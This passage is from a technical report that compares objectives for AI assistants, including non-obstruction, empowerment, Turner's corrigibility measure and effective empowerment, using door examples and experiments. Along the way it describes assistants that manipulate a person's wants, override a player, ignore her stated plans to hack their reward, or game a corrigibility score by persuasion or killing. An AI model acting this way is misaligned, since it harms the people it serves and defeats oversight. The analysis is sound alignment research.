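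The rule gives the right answer in the four-door example. Repairing door A raises her score from 0.62 to 0.90 when judged by her original wants, and doesn't lower it when judged by any of the other wants in the table. Making her want only B is worse when judged by her original wants, so the rule forbids it. But the result depends on which preferences she could come to have. If she might come to value quiet and want door A to stay shut, the repair is worse when judged by those preferences, and that alone is enough for the rule to forbid it. In Carroll and colleagues' own example of Bob, inaction is the only policy the rule allows.

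They conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and artificial, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The analysis also gives the objectives an advantage by assuming that the designers already know a person's possible preferences and how they change. I think the results are more persuasive as a warning against expecting a perfect formula than as evidence that all eight objectives are equally bad. Natural shifts reward, for instance, avoids the two most obvious failures in the four-door case.

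Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction often in practice, because inaction always passes its test. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself. They would instead let an assistant pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, within limits on how it may change her preferences. One limit caps the conflict between layers of her preferences, such as passing urges, practical goals and lasting values. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied she may be with the whole course of events when she judges it by the preferences she ends up with.

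Both limits seem easy to satisfy in the wrong way. Someone who wants only B has no conflicting wants about doors, so simplifying her wants could count as making them coherent. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because it relies on her final preferences, which the assistant has helped to shape. The proposal therefore depends heavily on a separate limit on manipulation. Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch for others to build on, and making that limit measurable looks like the hardest part.

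Part of the difficulty is that the score leaves out the person's view of the change itself. She might not mind losing interest in door A through boredom but strongly object to an assistant talking her out of it, even if she ended up wanting the same things either way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting scoring rules judge the move from one set of preferences to another. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* extends the question to whole populations, where the strength of alignment interacts with social networks and changing circumstances.

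### Leaving people no worse off for any goal

In 2020, Alex Turner applied attainable utility to people in a condition he called non-obstruction. The designers choose a set of goals that people might have. For each goal, they compare how well a person who acted on it would do with the AI system switched on and with it switched off. The system is non-obstructive if switching it on makes her no worse off for any goal in the set:

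V(on, *g*) ≥ V(off, *g*) for every goal *g* in the set.

In Turner's smallest example, a person without the AI can choose between doughnuts and dogs. When the AI is on, it chooses for her, and it can also choose pancakes. Whatever it picks, it obstructs her if she wanted one of the others. An AI that gave her money and then shut itself off would be much less likely to obstruct her, because what happened next would still depend on her goal.

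Non-obstruction resembles ParetoUD, which also compares the assistant with inaction across many possible preferences. ParetoUD rates what the person actually does by each set of preferences, whereas non-obstruction depends on what she would do if she had each goal. For the four doors, the goals can be getting through A, B, C or D, with attainable utilities of 0.50, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90. An assistant that repairs A raises the first and lowers none, so it passes. An assistant that repairs A but damages D, so that D opens only 60% of the time, fails, even though the average over the four doors rises from 0.80 to 0.825.

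Whether the condition forbids changing what she wants depends on how it models her behaviour. Turner's definition uses a human policy function, which takes a goal and returns what a person with that goal would do. If this function keeps her acting on the given goal throughout, a person who wants A still tries A, whatever the assistant has told her, and succeeds half the time. The four numbers then stay the same, so an assistant that makes her want only B meets the condition.

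Suppose instead that the function includes her reactions to persuasion. A person who starts out wanting A meets the assistant, comes to want B and never tries A again. Her attainable utility falls from 0.50 to zero for A and from 0.90 to zero for C and D, so the assistant fails. Turner seems to have this version in mind when he argues that non-obstruction prevents harmful manipulation. He describes a shopper who asks an AI for advice and ends up with blue shoes no matter which shoes she preferred. The AI has therefore obstructed most of the preferences she could have had.

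The second version is better at catching manipulation, but it can also penalize honest advice. If the assistant truthfully tells her that door A leads to a damp cellar, she may stop trying it, which counts as a loss for the goal of getting through A. If her goal was to find a dry room, the same advice helps her. The designers therefore have to describe goals in terms of what people ultimately care about, which brings back some of the guesswork that power objectives were meant to avoid.

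This version also permits lock-in, where the assistant keeps a person attached to the goal she started with, even if she would have outgrown it without the assistant. Doing this to each possible person would leave none of them worse off as judged by her starting goal. Non-obstruction gives the assistant no reason to do this, because it sets only a minimum, which the assistant can meet by doing nothing. But if the designers combine it with an objective that scores her by her original wants, it would not stop the assistant from keeping those wants in place.

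A strict version of the condition would also prevent the assistant from sharing some useful information. Suppose people are pursuing one goal but may later realize that they wanted another. The assistant knows a plan that achieves 99% as much for the first goal and far more for the second. Telling them about it could reduce what they achieve for the first goal by 1%, so the condition forbids it. A tolerance of 2% would allow this and similar tradeoffs, though someone would have to decide how large a loss is acceptable.

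The condition also protects people only as far as its model of them is accurate. Suppose the human policy function assumes that people plan skilfully. An assistant could then meet the condition while leaving them in a situation where a skilful planner would do well for every goal but an ordinary person's first mistake would be disastrous. Turner offered non-obstruction as a way to think about what people want from a correctable AI, and he doubted that anyone could work out the human policy function in practice.

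## Rewarding the number of outcomes a person could bring about

An assistant wouldn't need a human policy function if it counted the outcomes a person could bring about. It would need a model of her surroundings and the actions open to her, but not of her goals. Empowerment in its original technical sense is a count of this kind, defined as the channel capacity between a person's actions and what happens afterwards.

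### From communication lines to control

Channel capacity comes from communication theory. When someone sends a signal down a noisy line, mutual information measures, in bits, how much the received signal reveals about the one sent. It depends on both the line and how the sender chooses signals, because a sender who always transmits the same word reveals nothing, however clear the line is. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing signals could achieve, so it depends only on the line.

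In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated the surroundings of an animal or a robot as such a line. Its actions go in, and what it senses some steps later comes out. For a sequence of actions *A* and a later state *S*,

empowerment = max I(*A*; *S*), with the maximum taken over all ways of choosing *A*, and

I(*A*; *S*) = Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s*|*a*) log₂ [*p*(*s*|*a*) / *p*(*s*)].

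Here *p*(*a*) is the probability of choosing the sequence *a*, *p*(*s*|*a*) is the probability that *a* leads to *s*, and *p*(*s*) is the overall probability of *s*. If the result of every action is certain, the capacity is log₂ of the number of different results. For example, the capacity is 2 bits with four reachable rooms and 3 bits with eight.

Klyubin and his co-authors wanted one quantity to explain why a bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks status and a person seeks money, since each of these brings more options. They also mention the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players considered how many moves they had available. Counting moves is generally too crude, because two moves may have the same result and one move may have several possible results. Capacity accounts for both problems. For example, a second door into the same room doesn't increase capacity, and a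 door that often sticks increases it less than one that always opens.

An agent's empowerment in this version also depends on what it can sense. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect of this, it does not count as control, even though a neurosurgeon may see it happen. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as a measure of both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. Later authors often measure outcomes in the world instead, partly because control over what one senses is easy to gain. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that a mirror gives an agent a great deal of control over what it sees and hardly any over anything else.

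Neither version measures whether an outcome is useful. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. The flash adds to the animal's empowerment even if it serves no purpose.

### Why a single reading ignores wants

Suppose all four doors in the running example always open. If the person tried each equally often, the room she ended up in would give two bits of information about her choice. No other way of choosing would give more, so her capacity is 2 bits. It is still 2 bits if the assistant makes her want only B, only A or all four equally, because capacity is the maximum over every way she could choose, including ways she never would. Effective empowerment, a measure based on the choices she actually makes, would change with what she wants.

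The indifference to her wants remains if the doors stick as they did originally. If she stays in the corridor when a door fails to open, and nothing there shows which door she tried, her capacity is about 1.69 bits. Repairing door A raises it to 1.80, and none of the three changes to her wants affects it. Scoring an assistant on one such reading is therefore better than scoring it by her later wants, because the assistant has a reason to repair the door and no direct reason to manipulate her.

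But the assistant also has no reason to avoid manipulating her. If it talks her into wanting only B as a side effect of something else, the score doesn't fall. The score also doesn't reflect which repairs matter most to her. She wants A on 70% of days and D on 10%, but repairing a faulty D would add the same 0.11 bits as repairing a faulty A.

A commenter on Cannell's essay imagined a machine that encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Her capacity would be enormous, but she could not use it to get anything she wanted. In a smaller example, an assistant secretly shuffles the signs on the four doors. Each door still leads to a different room, so her capacity is still 2 bits, but she now reaches the room she wants only a quarter of the time. Heitzig and Potham give an inequality relating capacity to the number of goals a person can attain,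 but the two are different quantities.

### Replacing the laws of robotics

Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws require a robot to protect people from harm, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, argue that robots can't follow such rules because they don't understand words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. They propose three uses of channel capacity in place of the laws. A robot that maintains its own empowerment tends to preserve itself, and one that maintains a person's empowerment tends to protect her, since injury or death reduces what she can do. To replace the law of obedience, they measure how much the person's actions can influence the robot.

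This approach also gives a robot a way to act in an emergency, when shutting down might be the most dangerous choice. Salge and Polani present it as a rule of thumb, secondary to the robot's main task, and say it is not a complete account of ethical behaviour. Their demonstrations are simple proofs of principle.

They stress that the best possible way of choosing actions is used only to calculate how much empowerment each situation offers. A robot maximizing its own empowerment does not act that way. It calculates the empowerment of each situation it could reach next and moves to the one with the highest value. It might move to the edge of a cliff, because jumping is one more option, but it would not jump if the fall would break it. This is sensible for a robot, but an assistant that treats a person's options the same way will gain score when she becomes able to do something and may still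 lose score when she does it.

### Testing it on people

To apply the idea to assistance, Du and colleagues added the person's empowerment to whatever other reward the assistant had:

reward = original reward + *c* × the person's empowerment.

The number *c* sets how much her empowerment matters, and the assistant maximizes the total over time, with later rewards discounted. Du and colleagues estimated empowerment on their grid with heavy blocks by sampling 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. This was too slow for real-time use, so they also tried a stand-in that measures how widely the end states spread when actions are random.

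The stand-in was nearly as reliable as the slower measure but less efficient. When blocks trapped the simulated person in a corner, she reached her goal in 99% of trials under the stand-in, taking 8.79 steps on average, and in 100% under the slower measure, taking 5.24. The rare failures occurred when the assistant pushed a block onto her goal, as the goal-guessing assistant had also done. The stand-in doesn't depend on what she wants either, because it is calculated from random actions instead of hers. However, it doesn't separate control from chance. A rower in gusty wind may end up anywhere on the lake, so her possible positions spread widely even though she controls very little. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes roughly equal noise everywhere.

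They then tested it on Lunar Lander, a difficult computer game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot saw the player's last 20 inputs but not the flags, and could change what the thrusters did. It earned reward for successful landings, and one version also earned a bonus for how widely the craft's final positions were spread over ten random runs. With simulated players, the bonus helped most when the player often pressed the wrong button, raising successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. It made no real difference for a player who tended to repeat the previous action, who landed successfully 37.3% of the time with the bonus and 38.4% without.

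Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier when it had the bonus (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). Their sense of control averaged 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for asking several questions.

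The experiment is good evidence that a crude measure of options can help people with a hard task, but weaker evidence about their power. The player and the copilot steered the same craft, and the bonus measured where random thrusts could send it, not how much the player's own inputs determined where it went. Several participants said the helpful copilot steadied the craft but left them with less sideways control.

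When *c* was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The player wanted to land, but a craft on the ground has far fewer places to go than one in the air, so landing would have reduced the bonus.

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes a similar failure in a 2021 experiment by Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques. An assistant on a grid earned reward for keeping many positions within another agent's reach. It opened a door for that agent without knowing what the agent wanted. But when it planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the entrance to a narrow tunnel with the agent's prize at the far end, because the agent would have had fewer options inside. When it planned further ahead, it moved out of the way.

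### How wants return when readings add up

The copilot could only block the player, since it had no way to make him lose interest in landing. An assistant that talks to people could try to change what they want, but whether it has a reason to depends on how it combines readings taken at different times.

The following derivation is original to this report. A person has 8 units of money, and each unit gives her one distinct option, so *n* units give her log₂ *n* bits of capacity. The assistant adds up her capacity on two mornings, weighting them equally. She would love to spend 6 units today on a splendid dinner, which would open no new options. No money comes in overnight. The assistant can talk her out of wanting the dinner at no cost.

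| | First morning | Second morning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys the dinner | 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| The assistant has talked her out of wanting it | 3 bits | 3 bits | 6 bits |

Each morning's reading still doesn't depend directly on what she wants, but her wants affect what she does, which determines how much she has left the next morning. Over ten days, with no further income or spending, the totals are 12 bits if she buys the dinner and 30 if she doesn't. The assistant would gain just as much by hiding the restaurant's address, but changing her mind may be easier, and it might stop her from wanting the next dinner as well.

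The same thing can happen with the four doors, but only if the rooms leave her different options afterwards. Suppose the room behind A has no other exits and keeps her there until evening, while the other rooms each have four further doors. With a second reading added in the afternoon, her original wants give an expected 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 bits a day. Making her want only B raises this to 4, making her want all four equally raises it to 3.5, and making her want only A lowers it to 2.

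So the sum rewards wants that lead her to places with many options and use up little of what she has, whether or not those wants are simple or easy to satisfy. A hard and unusual ambition is fine if pursuing it uses up little, but a modest wish to settle down in one village may not be, because it rules out other ways of living.

The strength of the incentive depends on how much she has and how much she wants to spend. If she had 800 units instead of 8, the same 6-unit dinner would lower her power the next morning by only about 0.01 bits. An assistant that made her rich would therefore have little to gain from discouraging small pleasures. But wealth does not weaken the incentive if her plans grow with it. Giving away three quarters of her money lowers her power by 2 bits a day whether she starts with 8 units or 8 million, so the assistant would have as much reason to discourage a rich philanthropist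 as a poor one.

### Cannell's defence of long-run power

Cannell accepts that an assistant maximizing a person's long-run empowerment would favour saving over spending, but argues that she should mostly do this by her own values too, if she looks far enough ahead. Someone who hopes to found a school and someone who hopes to sail around the world should both begin by staying healthy, learning useful skills and saving money. Suppose we score each future state of the world by a person's true values, and multiply the score of a state *t* steps away by β^*t*, where β is just below 1 if she is patient. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* claims that, for a wide class of values, the best plan for her values and the best plan for her power become the same as β approaches 1.

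Cannell thinks that this makes power a safer target than an estimate of her values. Values drift, so a small error in a model of them grows over time. Accounting for that uncertainty leaves a very broad range of values that she might come to have, and he argues that maximizing her empowerment amounts to serving all of them. This resembles Arrow's proposal to weight options by possible preferences.

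He concedes that optimizing only for human empowerment might eventually remove some human values, though not most of them. He expects that people who were no longer biological and competed for resources would face the same pressure anyway. The assistant is also limited in how far it could change a person. To raise her empowerment, it must be able to find her in the future it predicts, so it must keep her recognizably the same person.

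Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that this limit protects very little. An AI that wants him to be powerful has reason to oppose whatever he would use the power for, because he may lose power by using it. The AI would therefore prefer him to want power as an end in itself, and would try to turn a sadist and a saint into the same sort of person. An identity check would only require that the changed person still count as him.

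Cannell replied that such an AI has no incentive to change a person's long-term values, because her power doesn't depend on what they are. He added that it might have an incentive to change her discount rate to match its own, which would make her more patient. This concession is significant because the manipulation in the dinner example consists entirely of making her more patient. Someone who always prefers more options next year to enjoyment this year will seldom spend much on anything she loves, whatever her long-term values are.

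Other commenters pointed out that people often choose to limit their options. A tourist may book a trip in a deep-sea submarine, and a protester may tie herself to a tree. Cannell answered that many such choices exchange one kind of power for another. The submarine trip costs money but brings knowledge and a story to tell, and an evening out with friends builds social ties. This fairly corrects the assumption that the dinner opens no new options. He agrees that some choices don't fit this explanation, such as an expensive meal eaten alone. He would use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which explains the "almost" in his title.

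He also dismissed the hovering copilot as a result of poor settings and a very short game. He argued that if the craft had limited fuel and its pilot had years of work to do after landing, empowerment would favour a safe landing. That seems right about the game, but a longer horizon helps only when a person wants something that eventually gives her more options, so it would not help a pilot who wants to land and retire.

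The deeper disagreement is with Steven Byrnes, the commenter who raised the Monday brainwashing case. He objects to losing the wants that power does not require because he thinks they determine whether the distant future contains a rich and varied civilization or nothing but paperclips. He accepts that these wants may drift, but he would like them to develop out of what people care about now rather than be deleted or replaced at random.

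Cannell answered that our descendants would still have many different aims, and that the pursuit of power would lead naturally to a varied and cosmopolitan society. He added that nearly all the values that depart from power are connected with sex. Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, called this an overstatement, since people also care about raising children. He argues that evolution gave people many separate drives, such as a fear of heights, which tend to preserve their options without being desires for options. In new circumstances, such drives can stop preserving options. Cannell thinks that infants acquire most of these drives, including the desire for status, by learning to control their surroundings.

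Even if Cannell is right about infants, an adult's wants may not be replaceable. Someone may have come to love music because it once helped her make friends, and now love it for itself. If an assistant gave her more friends but took away the music, she would lose something she cares about.

His mathematical argument also has a gap. Suppose that on each day, the best way to serve a very patient person's values is to increase her power. An assistant that does this every day will never reach the day on which she uses it. Aiming for power is reasonable early in a long plan, but something else has to determine when she should start using it. In Cannell's proposal, that would be the learned model of human values, but he relied on power because of that model's errors.

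### Control over the assistant itself

A person's capacity to influence the world includes her capacity to correct her assistant. In the summer of 2020, Alex Turner worked out a measure of this second capacity, which he calls policy-modification corrigibility. "Corrigible" here means open to correction. The formula is again a channel capacity, but with policies in place of actions and outcomes:

corrigibility = max I(the person's policy now; the assistant's policy at a later time), with the maximum taken over all ways of choosing among the policies she could follow.

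If the person can install any one of four policies in the assistant, and every attempt would succeed, the score is 2 bits. An assistant that disables the terminal she would use to install them scores zero. An assistant that copies her movements but always follows the same policy also scores zero, because nothing she does changes that policy.

The measure gives a limited way to detect manipulation. Turner distinguishes persuasion, which a person can ignore if she tries, from manipulation, which overrides whatever policy she was following. Persuasion does not change the score. Suppose manipulation cancels half of her attempts to correct the assistant, each time leaving it with its old policy, which is not one of the four. The score then falls to 1 bit. If she ends up installing the same policy on every attempt, the score falls to zero.

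However, because the formula takes a maximum, the score doesn't depend on which correction she wants to make. An assistant could persuade her that it needs no correcting and keep its full score, provided she could still correct it if she chose to. Turner also notes that it might manipulate her into making different corrections in different circumstances, which could keep the score high. In his most extreme example, the assistant kills her just before faithfully carrying out her correction. It still counts as highly corrigible because her policy determined its later policy. He considers the formula useful for describing one aspect of correction, but definitely unsafe for a capable AI to maximize.

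The restriction to policies that the person can actually follow could help with changes in what she wants. Cannell raises a related point about capacity in general. Anyone could type the string of characters that would unlock billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation would treat that money as already hers, although she has no feasible way to work out the string. A realistic measure has to leave out actions she could never find. If it also left out actions she could no longer bring herself to take, conditioning her so thoroughly that she could try only door B would reduce her capacity from 2 bits to zero. But if gentler persuasion left her able to try the other doors and she just never did, her capacity would stay at 2 bits.

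## Rewarding the influence a person actually exerts

If an assistant persuades a person never to try doors A, C and D, channel capacity doesn't fall, but a measure based on the choices she actually makes would fall. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proposes such a measure, called effective empowerment. It penalizes an assistant for narrowing her wants to a single door, but it also gives a low score to settled wants she arrived at on her own, and it rewards an assistant for making her wants more varied.

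### Counting the choices people make

The measure starts from the mutual information between what the person does now, *a*, and a later situation, *s*⁺, given the current situation *s*:

I(*a*; *s*⁺ | *s*) = the average of log [*p*(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*) / *p*(*s*⁺ | *s*)].

The ratio compares how likely the later situation was given her action with how likely it was for someone who didn't know her action. The later situation lies a random number of steps ahead, about 1/(1 − γ) on average, or ten steps if γ is 0.9. The assistant's objective adds these terms up over time:

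effective empowerment = the expected value of Σ γ^*t* × I(*a*ₜ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ), summed over the steps *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The formula averages over the actions the person actually takes with the assistant present, and it contains no maximum. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), which studies harm to bystanders, draws the same distinction between mutual information and its maximum.

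One reason to drop the maximum is that an assistant can observe how someone behaves but not how she would behave under every other policy. Another is that capacity counts influence over things nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three moves. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets her flip any of seven unrelated switches. Another freezes the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she has. Her capacity is 9 bits with the first assistant and about 3.7 with the second, so an assistant that maximized capacity would give her the switches, even though a person pursuing a goal has no reason to touch them. Her actual behaviour carries no information with the first assistant and 2 bits with the second, so measuring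 actual influence correctly ranks the second assistant higher.

The two measures also disagree in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations and a simulated person who always took the best action for her goal. The same situation scored highest on both capacity and the influence she actually exerted in only 57.8% of the environments.

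### Learning the score from behaviour

To calculate the ratio directly, an assistant would need to know the person's policy and how the world responds to it. Myers and colleagues estimate the ratio with neural networks. Given a batch of moments and a batch of later situations, the networks learn to give high scores to pairs in which the situation followed the moment. One score uses the current situation, the assistant's action and the person's action, while a second leaves out the person's action. The difference between the two estimates the logarithm of the ratio, up to a constant that does not affect which policy is best. The assistant receives this difference as its reward and learns by trial and error while the networks' estimates continue to improve.

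Both matching scores take the assistant's own action into account, so the assistant gains little by dictating to her. If it forces her to a different door every morning, anyone who knows what it did can predict where she will end up, and her own action adds no information.

They tested the method on the grid with heavy blocks that Du and colleagues had used, and on *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. With two blocks on the grid, the new method ended up about as good as Du and colleagues' method, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In *Overcooked*, the simulated person imitated recorded human play, and Myers and colleagues report these average rewards:

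| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring her reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beat the random assistant, a surprisingly strong competitor, by 21% to 40%. In one kitchen, the trained assistant had learned to follow the person's lead. It waited for her to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full.

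This is reasonable evidence that the method produces useful help in small games. No real people took part, and as in Du and colleagues' grid tests, the assistant could not change what anyone wanted.

### Why settled wants score nothing

Suppose the four doors always open. When the person goes through A, which she does on 70% of days, the ratio is 1/0.7, and its logarithm is 0.515 bits. When she goes through one of the others, the ratio is 1/0.1, and its logarithm is 3.32 bits. Her average is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 3.32 ≈ 1.36 bits. If she wanted all four doors equally, every choice would give 2 bits. If she wanted only B, the ratio would always be 1 and its logarithm 0, so she would have no effective empowerment even though she got what she wanted every day.

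The pattern is similar if the doors stick as they did originally and she stays in the corridor when one fails to open:

| What the assistant does | Doors always open | Doors stick as at first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.36 bits | 1.16 bits |
| Repairs door A | no repair needed | 1.22 bits |
| Makes her want only B | 0 | 0 |
| Makes her want all four equally | 2 bits | 1.69 bits |
| Makes her want only A | 0 | 0 |

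Repairing door A adds 0.06 bits. Making her want all four doors equally adds 0.53, more than eight times as much. An assistant scored on attainable utility, judged by what she later wants, could gain as much by making her want only B as by repairing A. Under the present measure, making her want only B reduces its score to zero. The assistant now has reason to make her goals more varied rather than easier to satisfy.

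The penalty applies however a person's wants became settled. A cellist who practises every morning, and would do nothing else with the time, exerts almost no influence in this sense, because anyone could predict her mornings. An assistant can raise her score by interesting her in sailing, chess and property. These new interests might be good for her, but the score would rise just as much if they left her restless and unable to stick with anything. Max Harms, who worked on a different measure of power, has warned about an assistant that makes a person's values random.

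She can also score highly without having varied wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the influence a person exerts divides exactly into two parts. One is how much the outcome reveals about her goal, and the other is variation in her actions that her goal does not explain, such as experiments, slips and coin tosses. Suppose she wants B every day but gets confused on 30% of days and tries one of the other doors, each equally often. Her score is again 1.36 bits, even though she misses the room she wants on those days. If the assistant cured her confusion, the score would fall to zero. An objective meant to help people get what they want can therefore reward keeping them indecisive.

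Her wants also stop adding to the score once the assistant can observe them. The formula measures what her action reveals *given the current situation*. If she mentions at breakfast which door she wants, and the assistant's description of the situation includes the remark, walking to that door reveals nothing new. Her score falls from 1.36 bits to 0, even though her wants are as varied as before. The assistant would therefore get a higher score by ignoring what she says about her plans. Myers and colleagues assume that the person and the assistant share the same view of the situation, and they warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could engage in reward hacking, getting a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

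### What the theorem guarantees

The case for the objective rests partly on a theorem that links it to how well people do by their own standards. Let *E* be the person's effective empowerment and *J* her expected reward, averaged over the goals she might have. Under the assumptions below,

√*E* ≤ (β/e) × *J*,

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones. Rearranged, this gives *J* ≥ (e/β) × √*E*. A high score therefore guarantees some average reward.

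The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The person is more likely to take an action the better it serves her goal, given how the assistant behaves.
- Her possible goals are spread uniformly over all the ways of valuing the situations in the environment.
- It is possible to reach every situation eventually.
- The horizon is long, meaning that γ is close enough to 1.

The guarantee works in only one direction, because a score of zero is compatible with any reward, including that of a person who wants only B and gets it every day. The guarantee also shrinks as the person gets better at pursuing her goals. For a given score, doubling β halves it.

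The first assumption excludes cases like the shuffled door signs. In a similar example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person with two possible goals has a device that delivers the right one 90% of the time, until someone swaps its outcomes. If she keeps using the device as before, she never gets what she wants, but the outcomes still carry 0.9 bits of information about her goal. The theorem assumes that she knows about the swap and presses the other button, so it doesn't cover a person who doesn't understand her assistant.

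The second assumption matters most for changes of goals. The proof shows that over a long horizon, the person's actions can't reveal more about later situations than they reveal about her goal. If her goal is certain from the start, her actions can reveal nothing more about it, and the score is zero. The theorem avoids this case by assuming that her goals vary as widely as possible. It also treats the spread of goals as given, so it compares ways of helping a person with those goals and doesn't cover an assistant that changes them.

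In the four-door example, her original wants, at 70/10/10/10, don't fit the assumption well, and four equal wants would fit it much better. An assistant that made her want everything equally would be turning her into the sort of person the theorem describes, so a designer who checked the assumption afterwards would find that it fit her better than before.

### Whether a fixed policy would prevent this

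An assistant may be able to change what a person wants even if she follows a fixed policy, as the imitated cook in *Overcooked* did. The assistant cannot alter the policy, but it can put her in different situations. That would not change what she wants if her policy responded only to blocks and onions, but a realistic policy also responds to what she has heard. For example, the rule "try A unless someone has told me three times that B is nicer" is fixed, yet an assistant that can talk can use it to change which door she wants. The proof by Myers and colleagues allows such rules because it lets her actions depend on the whole history of past situations and actions.

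Their method also doesn't require the person's policy to be fixed. In their setup, the person and the assistant learn together, each adapting to the other, and the researchers say their experiments also cover a person who updates her policy during training. Learning together is more realistic, and it gives the assistant a second way to influence what the person does.

Ruling out the incentive requires assuming that nothing the assistant does affects her goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explicitly assume in their model that she receives her goal before the interaction begins, from a distribution that doesn't depend on the assistant's policy. This is harmless if the assistant only moves blocks, but an assistant that gives advice every day could change her goals, and the assumption excludes that possibility.

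Even with fixed goals, summing the score over time would still give the assistant a reason to interfere, as it did with the splendid dinner. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and that nobody would want an assistant to make it harder for them to have one. Under effective empowerment the problem may be worse, because a baby also imposes a predictable routine, which lowers the score.

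Kanwal and Tran argue that a measure of a person's control should cover more than the outside world when the system also shapes what she believes and values. They propose that an assistant unsure of her goals should preserve her ability to develop them and avoid steering her onto a course that narrows that ability. They correctly identify what the formula leaves out, and their proposal would count against an assistant that talked her into wanting only B. But the proposal needs a way to distinguish keeping her open to change from keeping her unsettled, because a person who has made up her mind is, in one sense, less flexible than one who can't.

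### Writing the predictable part and stopping

Ellis and colleagues adapted effective empowerment to language models that help people write programs. Here the situation is the text of the program so far. The assistant suggests text, which the programmer accepts or rejects before writing some of her own. When the next line is one that any programmer would write, typing it gives her little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant can write it for her.

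They turned this into a simple way of preparing training examples:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely each successive piece of the actual continuation was, and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Keep the longest stretch for which the product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the model gives the next five pieces probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. Their product is 0.81 after four pieces and 0.33 after five. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write four pieces and leave the fifth to the programmer. The main simulations used a threshold of about 0.8, but the study with real people used about 0.06, which let the assistant write much less predictable text.

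The connection with effective empowerment is an inequality. The text the programmer writes next can't carry more information about the finished program than it contains in total, so text that is easy to predict must have little influence. Text that is hard to predict doesn't always have much influence, though. The wording of a comment may be hard for a model to predict even though nothing in the program depends on it, and the assistant would stop there as if it had reached an important decision. Ellis and colleagues call the estimate rough, and they count only the programmer's next action and ignore her later influence.

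### How the coding assistant performed

In the user study, each participant worked on one of two small programming problems. They spent 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant had the new training. The other was the same model without that training, and its suggestions were limited to 20 pieces of text.

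Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) preferred the trained assistant. The p-value of 0.015 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Participants accepted 8.08% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, a relative increase of 31%. The trained assistant also made 38% fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. These rates imply that each person accepted around 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other, so the trained assistant interrupted people less but didn't increase the amount of help they accepted. Participants also deleted 26% fewer characters per suggestion accepted from the trained assistant, but this is harder to interpret because the other assistant's suggestions were almost twice as long and left more to delete. The difference in how relevant people found the suggestions was not statistically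 significant.

The study is small, but it supports the idea that programmers like an assistant that stops at the right point. It did not measure whether they had more control over the programs they wrote. It also did not compare the trained assistant with one that simply made fewer and shorter suggestions, which might have been just as popular.

The simulations tested this more directly. A large language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems, and the researchers checked whether the finished program passed every test. The 2025 abstract reports that the new training raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline that learned from the same programs without the stopping rule. Ellis and colleagues leave that figure out of the abstract of the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. In the detailed results, only one of six combinations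 of assistant and simulated programmer comes close to it when the baseline always learned to write 20 pieces of text. The success rate in that combination rose from 9.7% to 28.2%, while the increases in the other five were between 31% and 151%. The increase over the best competing assistant in each combination ranged from 10% to 151%. The new method had the highest success rate in all six, which is decent evidence that the stopping rule helps.

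### Why recorded text removes the incentive

This assistant's training is based on an objective that rewards varied goals, yet it gave the assistant no reason to change what anyone wants. Every training example comes from a finished program, so nothing the assistant writes during training can change the programmer's goals or the code that follows. A suggestion that would have led the programmer to a different design gets no credit, because it doesn't match the finished program. The model that estimates predictability also stays fixed.

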